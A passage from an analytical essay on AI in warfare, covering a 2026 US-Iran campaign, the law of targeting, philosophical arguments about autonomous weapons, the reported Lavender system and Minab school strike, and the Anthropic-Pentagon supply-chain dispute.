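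*No victory, no defeat* (Hussain, 2026) noted at the time that many analysts expected the agreement to collapse. By July American and Iranian forces were fighting again, so the missile threat remained. In early August, Small Wars Journal wrote that Iran's threats were still keeping ships out of the strait.

### Success or failure?

People who call the campaign against Iran a success mostly point to what it destroyed. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called it "a historic and overwhelming victory on the battlefield." Joseph Votel, a retired general who once commanded American forces in the region, said it had dismantled a lot of Iran's military capabilities. The Indian Express' *What Trump achieved and failed to achieve in the Iran war* lists one of the five aims as met, two as partly met and two as not met.

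The best case for success is that weakening Iran was worthwhile even without an agreement, because its neighbours will have fewer missiles to intercept. But Iran can rebuild its missile factories over the years, and the closure of the strait did economic harm from the first weeks. The results also fit Sullivan's distinction between aims that brute force can achieve and aims that depend on the opponent's consent. The campaign clearly achieved only the aim of breaking Iran's conventional forces, which needed only brute force. Ending the nuclear programme and the support for militias depended largely on Iran's consent.

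The defence analyst John Arquilla concludes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that "strategic air power, even AI-aided, failed yet again". By strategic air power he means bombing the enemy's homeland rather than supporting troops. He blames the Air Force for a century-old belief that such bombing can win wars by itself, and says generals have told him they hope AI will finally make it work. He thinks Iran, Gaza and Lebanon prove that it won't. He expects AI to help much more with drones that support ground troops, and with maintenance and supply.

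His verdict on the political result is hard to dispute, but "prove" is too strong. American planners used AI mainly to find and rank targets, so the war shows that faster targeting was not enough, but not what better advice on strategy would have done. Small Wars Journal's summary of Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* gives a different explanation: the United States failed to exploit the pace of its first strikes and so gave Iran time to recover and adapt. If that is right, the fault lay partly in how the Americans used air power.

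Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, said at the CFR event that Iran had decided from the start not to fight conventionally, because it knew it would lose. In Arreguín-Toft's terms, Iran chose an indirect approach. Breaking Defense (2026) offers an explanation closer to Mack's, that Iran could bear devastation because it was fighting for survival, while the United States had less at stake and wanted to escape the inconvenience. The number of targets American forces could strike in a day matters little in either explanation.

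### Nuclear retaliation

Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack, and some analysts told KIOS that the war might make its new leaders more determined to get them. Defeating a nuclear-armed state in a conventional war can be dangerous for the winner, because a government that expects to fall may see little reason not to use its nuclear weapons. The stronger side therefore has to limit its aims or destroy those weapons first.

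Nuclear weapons don't deter every attack. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 although Israel probably had a nuclear bomb by then. A country with stronger conventional forces can still take things that its opponent wouldn't start a nuclear war to keep.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might remove the limit by letting one country disarm another. Hidden forces may be getting easier to find even without AI. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *International Security* in 2017 that accurate missiles and better sensors had already made nuclear arsenals far more vulnerable. AI could make them more vulnerable still by combining faint clues from many sensors and predicting where launchers are hidden.

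But the attacker's weapons must be almost perfectly reliable. If a rival has 100 launchers and a strike has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 90% would require 99.9% reliability against each launcher. Launchers can also move. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, a launcher lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel about 17 kilometres in that time. AI can speed up detection but not the missile's flight, so the attacker would need closer weapons or missiles that can change course on the way. Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks most radio waves and light.

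A cyberattack on the enemy's command network might disable every launcher at once through a single flaw, but the defender can guard against that by letting local commanders fire if they lose contact. Russia still has a semi-automatic system for retaliating after its leaders have died, according to Arquilla. A country that fears a disarming strike may also decide to launch at the first warning. AI that raised the chance of a perfect strike from 1% to 40% might therefore make a crisis much more dangerous without giving anyone an advantage they would dare to use.

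### Could better thinking ease the political limits?

Many political failures look like mistakes that better reasoning might have prevented. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started large interstate wars won 55% of the 79 fought between 1815 and 1991, but only 33% of the 23 since 1945. They blame a growing tendency to miscalculate. In the casualty example, an adviser who could estimate the enemy's resolve exactly would tell the government to fight only when the war would involve fewer than 10,000 casualties. The government would then start far fewer wars and win all of them. Pape says that effective air power depends on "understanding the enemy", which is cognitive work.

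James Fearon's 1995 model of bargaining explains why countries might fight even when both would prefer a peaceful deal. For example, two countries might dispute territory worth 100 points. Country A would win a war with 70% probability, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. War is therefore worth 60 points to A and 20 to B, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 60 and 80. They may still fight because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to exaggerate. They may also fight because neither can be sure the other will keep the deal.

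AI could reduce the problem of hidden information by exposing bluffs and proposing deals that people had missed, although both sides could also use it to bluff better. It would help less when one side expects the other to break its promises. Iran's leaders could understand an American offer and still distrust it because Trump left the previous nuclear agreement in 2018.

In the model, greater capability can also bring political gains without a war. If AI raises A's chance of winning to 90%, A can demand at least 80 points instead of 60, provided B believes the new odds. But if B sees the change coming, it may choose to fight now, while war is still worth 20 points to it, rather than wait for a deal worth less.

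Machines can already negotiate in simple settings. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. But every player in Diplomacy has the same goal, and the language models in Payne's crisis games never made a concession.

Good advice also helps only if leaders want to follow it. Military planners had warned for decades that Iran might close the strait. The United States and Israel disagreed about whether a settlement should stop Israel's campaign in Lebanon, and the memorandum required the fighting there to end despite Israel's strong objections. Trump said the stock market had influenced him during the negotiations, and that he didn't want to be compared with Herbert Hoover, who was president during the 1929 crash.

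## Moral and legal arguments about delegating war to machines

Suppose the fictional drone brigade lets its software choose what to attack, and a drone's camera shows a man climbing down from a covered lorry with something long in his hands. Engineers can test the software's ability to tell a rifle from a shovel. Whether the brigade may leave the decision to kill him to software is a separate question, one of permission. If he turns out to be a farmer with a shovel, someone should also be held accountable for his death.

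The claim that war is mostly cognitive work is only about ability. Even if a machine judged better than any officer, it would still be an open question whether it should be allowed to make an officer's decisions and who would be accountable for them, just as a lawyer who knows the law better than any judge isn't thereby entitled to sentence people. But if machines killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, that would be a strong reason to allow them.

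Most of the debate is about autonomous weapons. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Israel's Lavender and the American Maven recommend targets to people who then decide, so they are not autonomous weapons. But many of the same arguments apply if those people approve nearly everything without checking.

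### The law of targeting

The main written rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires *distinction*. Armed forces must tell civilians from combatants and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 adds *proportionality*, forbidding attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires *precautions*. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally treat these core rules as customary law, which binds every state.

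In the case of the lorry, distinction is mostly what Goldfarb and Lindsay call prediction, and machines may eventually do it well. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the article does not specify how much doubt is enough. Whoever sets the software to attack at 80% certainty instead of 99% therefore makes a legal decision about every later target without seeing any of them.

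Proportionality is harder to automate. If four civilians are standing near a lorry full of army fuel, someone has to weigh their lives against the value of destroying the fuel, and the treaty doesn't say how. Software could learn from commanders' past decisions, but it would also learn their mistakes, and the value of the fuel depends on what the army plans to do next.

The duty to take precautions may become stricter as AI improves, because it covers whatever precautions are feasible. If software can compare a target file with this month's satellite images in a minute, an army that owns the software can hardly claim it had no time to check.

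### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He expects machines to break the rules less often than people do, though not to be perfect. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life, so it can wait to see whether a man with a shovel is dangerous. It also feels no fear or anger and doesn't avenge a dead friend. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. He proposes an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any shot the coded rules don't permit.

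The best reply is that many civilian deaths result from wrong information rather than fear, and a governor that receives the same information will approve the same strike. Machines may also all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 2% chance of wrongly killing a civilian on a given day, which gives about 20 such deaths a day. Now suppose 1,000 drones with the same software flaw replace them. On one day in a hundred, an unusual combination of light and clothing triggers the flaw, and every drone kills a civilian. The average is only ten deaths a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day, perhaps before anyone can switch the drones off. But engineers could correct the flaw in the whole fleet by the next morning, and no army can change its soldiers' habits that quickly.

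Arkin's claim is therefore about what machines can do, and in principle a test could settle it for a given weapon and setting. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often autonomous weapons and soldiers harm civilians under the same conditions. Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines meet the standard he sets.

### Strawser's duty to spare soldiers

In *Moral Predators* (2010), the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that using drones can be a duty. If a commander orders a soldier to do something worthwhile, and a drone could do it just as well without risking the soldier's life, the commander has no right to impose that risk. Strawser was defending remotely piloted drones, not weapons that choose their own targets, but his principle seems to cover both.

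His principle applies only when other things are equal. If clearing a house with infantry would kill two of the attacker's soldiers and one civilian on average, and bombing it would kill three civilians and no soldiers, the principle doesn't settle which to choose. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO lost nobody to enemy fire, partly because its pilots flew high enough to avoid most air defences. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from the bombing, and critics argued that pilots flying lower would have identified some targets better.

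Another objection is that a government that risks no soldiers will go to war more readily. A defender of Strawser can answer that the same objection applies to body armour and field hospitals, which nobody wants to abolish. That answer is fair but incomplete, because body armour only reduces the number of soldiers killed, while an army of machines might reduce it to zero. Voters would then have much less reason to ask what the war is for. Still, the duty Strawser argues for seems hard to deny when a government is defending its own people against invasion.

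### Sparrow's gap in responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war is fought justly only if someone can fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths. He considers who that might be when an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone. The programmers may have warned the army that the system would sometimes err, and they couldn't foresee what it would learn in use. The commander didn't choose the target, and the machine that chose it can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if no one can fairly be blamed.

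*Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, probably gives the best reply. It compares weapons with engineered products such as bridges, for which a regulator sets a tolerable failure rate. Suppose a state allows one wrongful death per 1,000 strikes. If the weapon causes three, somebody is to blame, either the maker for selling a faulty product or the army for misusing it. If it causes one, nobody may be to blame for that death, which is also true of many deaths in wars between people. The comparison leaves out that people who cross a bridge benefit from it and can vote for stricter standards, while a farmer has no say in the rate at which a foreign army may kill him by mistake.

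Sparrow's responsibility gap also concerns individuals more than states. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever equipment they use, but a criminal court can normally convict only a person who acted with knowledge or intent.

A 2012 paper by Thomas Hellström, summarised in MINT Research's literature review *AI in War and by the Military*, predicts that people will increasingly blame the weapon for a death, because they want someone to blame and the machine is a convenient choice. The review also raises the question of why an institution would close a gap in responsibility that serves its interests. This suggests that outsiders would have to assign responsibility before a weapon enters service, because an army has little incentive to do so after an accident.

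### Asaro, Renic and Schwarz on killing without judgment

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro argues that a decision to kill requires a person who understands what it means to end a life and who could decide not to, even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. He compares killing in war with a court's decision. Defendants are owed a human being's consideration of their case, even if a computer would always convict the right people.

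But soldiers don't judge each enemy's case as a court would. The law lets them kill enemy combatants because they are combatants, even in their sleep, and an artillery crew that fires at a map reference considers nobody individually. The human judgment comes earlier, when a commander decides that only enemy troops are likely to be at that spot in the next few minutes. A commander who releases autonomous drones over the same spot for ten minutes makes much the same judgment. If the drones operate across a whole province for a month, the commander's judgment is so remote from each death that it barely counts as one. Lacey's "last order" for a whole war would be even more remote. So Asaro's argument seems to support limits on how long and how widely a weapon may act on one human decision, more than it supports a complete ban.

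Insisting on human judgment may also lead to more civilian deaths. If machines would kill 60 civilians where soldiers would kill 100, using soldiers would mean 40 more deaths. Asaro could answer that people have a right not to be killed by an automatic process, even if machines would kill fewer people. Whether someone finds that persuasive probably depends on whether they imagine being the machine's target or one of the 40 people who would die only if soldiers were used.

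In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute the idea that emotion makes war cruel. They point out that the largest organised killings in history depended on calm administration. Officials sorted people into categories, divided the work into small tasks and removed occasions for pity. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons continue this pattern, because they treat the target as a set of data and dull the moral sense of the people who run them. Emotions can also stop a massacre. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the villagers and the soldiers who were murdering them, and saved some of the villagers. But by most accounts anger over dead comrades was one reason for the killing, as Arkin would expect.

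One reply to Renic and Schwarz is that bureaucratic procedure also protects people, through no-strike lists, legal reviews and records that prosecutors can read. Whether a bureaucracy restrains killing or speeds it up depends on what its members are rewarded for, and AI could strengthen either tendency.

### Twenty seconds with Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that it rated most of Gaza's population by how likely each person was to be a militant, and at one stage marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the sources, the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the people marked had little or no connection to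 militant groups.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. No outsider has been able to check the logs.

A system that is rarely wrong about civilians can still produce a bad target list, as with the launchers hidden among lorries. If ten per cent of the 37,000 people on the list were civilians, the system would have wrongly listed 3,700 people. In a civilian population of a little over two million, it would still have been right about more than 99.8% of civilians.

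If the officers' account is accurate, the approvals are hard to reconcile with Article 57. An officer who checks only that the target is a man will catch some errors, such as a militant's phone that now belongs to his sister, but will miss a policeman or an aid worker whose pattern of calls resembles a militant's. Twenty seconds can be enough to recognise a tank, but nobody can assess a man's phone records and contacts that fast.

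The army could have spent more time on each file. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 files comes to about 6,200 hours, or 62 hours each for 100 officers. If that work had caught half the errors, it would have taken 1,850 wrongly marked people off the list. This assumes the files contained enough information for a careful reader to find the mistakes, and outsiders don't know whether they did.

The sources also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A fixed allowance is easy to automate, but it is a poor substitute for the judgment Article 51 requires about the advantage expected from each attack. The errors make this worse, because ten of every hundred strikes would target the wrong man, killing him and those near him for no military advantage.

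### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. There is no final count of the dead.

| Origin of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Early claim by Iranian officials | 150 students |
| Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
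| UN fact-finding mission, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) | At least 156 |
| Iranian state media, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* | 168, most of them children |

Republic World's *Minab Bloodshed* (2026) reported the early claim in March and noted that nobody had verified it independently. Later counts of the children killed are lower, but most counts of total deaths fall between 150 and 170.

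Two inquiries have examined the strike. The Pentagon has not published its own, but officials involved in it told the Los Angeles Times about a series of smaller failures. American databases still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The government's demand for an overwhelming first day then left planners less time to finalise the targets.

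In September, the UN's mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack when it struck a school, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site but didn't verify it adequately. It called this reckless because they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Gulf News adds that the mission ruled out a stray missile and considered the school the intended point of impact. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which isn't legally binding.

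Under the law of targeting, the main question in this case is whether the planners took adequate precautions, which means doing everything feasible to check the target. Pictures of a playground at the school had been available for eight years. Planners who believed the school was a naval headquarters would have thought they were respecting distinction, and would have expected few civilian deaths when they considered proportionality. The law is less clear on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

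AI's role in the strike is unsettled. Planners entered the site into Maven with many others, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. According to the officials, some American staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI chose the school by itself. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says people kept final authority over what to strike.

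Outdated records can cause such a disaster without any AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and that their databases didn't show the embassy's new address. China did not accept this explanation. AI might have prevented the strike on the school, since it is well suited to comparing old records with new images. After that strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and one person told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies.

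The Minab strike fits Renic and Schwarz's account better than Arkin's. As far as is known, nobody involved was frightened or vengeful. The people who chose the target followed a procedure that contained a false entry, and a robot without emotions would have hit the same building.

### How long anyone looked

It is tempting to divide the first day of the campaign, 86,400 seconds, by its roughly 1,000 targets and conclude that each got about 86 seconds of review. But that division gives the average interval between strikes. If 50 teams work in parallel, each handles 20 targets in the day and has 72 minutes for each. In general,

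review time per target = number of teams × working time ÷ number of targets.

The working time also includes any preparation before the war, just as a factory that finishes a car every minute takes longer than a minute to build each one.

The same mistake can also make a review look more thorough than it was. A file may spend three days in the system and pass six desks, but if each person glances at it for 20 seconds, it gets two minutes of attention. The 20-second figure for Lavender is a different kind of evidence, because it comes from an officer describing his own work. There is no such figure for Minab. The officials said only that compiling lists of proposed targets, which used to take staff hours, took several minutes with Maven. To learn how carefully anyone checked the school, an investigator would need logs showing who opened the file, for how long, and which images they looked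 at. MINT Research notes that "meaningful human control" appears constantly in the literature, but that writers hardly ever specify what to measure. It suggests review times and audit trails as possible measures.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who specialised in such checks. The Los Angeles Times reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced the civilian-harm team at the command for the Middle East from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the school. Ten people dividing up 1,000 targets, and spending 15 minutes on each, would have finished in 25 working hours. They might not have spotted the mistake, but the checks would have taken little time compared with the weeks of preparation.

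### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate, so deciding where and when to switch a weapon on could be enough.

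The main international forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommending whether it should be binding.

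Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to begin formal negotiations failed. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest. Until states agree on new rules, the existing law of targeting applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon.

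### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An argument over autonomous weapons has also reached the American courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

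Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she accepted the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers but not to punish one for its opinions. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court read this law as requiring only a reasonable fear that Claude might prove unreliable for the military, not a hostile motive. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

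Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He said its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The court cases describe a much narrower refusal, covering two uses.

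The underlying moral question is who may set limits on a military machine. The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government but not a software company, and that a commander has to know in advance what a system will do. On the other side, a company has no general duty to supply its product for every lawful use, and the law may not yet cover a new danger. Seventeen former security officials told the appeals court that the Anthropic ruling would discourage AI companies from building in safeguards at all (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

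The ruling also raises a problem for Arkin. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". Arkin's ethical governor is supposed to do that when an order is unlawful. The cases differ, because the governor would enforce the laws of war and Anthropic's limits go beyond them. But a soldier in battle can't easily tell a lawful veto from a malfunction, and an army whose main fear is that machines will refuse orders probably won't buy ones designed to do so.

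### Legitimacy as a military resource

Some writers think moral restraint also makes an army stronger. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that good oversight of AI targeting is a strategic advantage. He describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition, anger a country whose help is needed for a settlement, or lead local people to stop passing information to the army.

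Some of these losses reduce military capability directly. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The US 4th Infantry Division, whose equipment was waiting on ships in the Mediterranean, had to go through Kuwait instead and missed the main invasion. The US could not have opened the northern front without Turkish consent, whatever orders it gave or algorithms it used. Losing a supplier such as Anthropic similarly reduces capability, although the Pentagon seems to have replaced Claude fairly quickly.

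The evidence is mixed on whether killing civilians loses an army local cooperation. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) found that insurgent attacks in Iraq rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, where Russian artillery often fired at random, found that insurgent attacks from shelled villages fell by 24% relative to similar villages that the Russians hadn't shelled. Coalition forces in Iraq depended on residents for tips, while the Russian army depended on them less and was willing to terrorise them.

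Legitimacy is therefore part of military capability for armies that depend on others for bases, information or software, as most democracies do when they fight abroad. An army fighting alone on its own border needs much less of it. For that army, the argument against bombing a school has to be the harm to the children, which is just as strong an argument if the bombing achieves its military aim.
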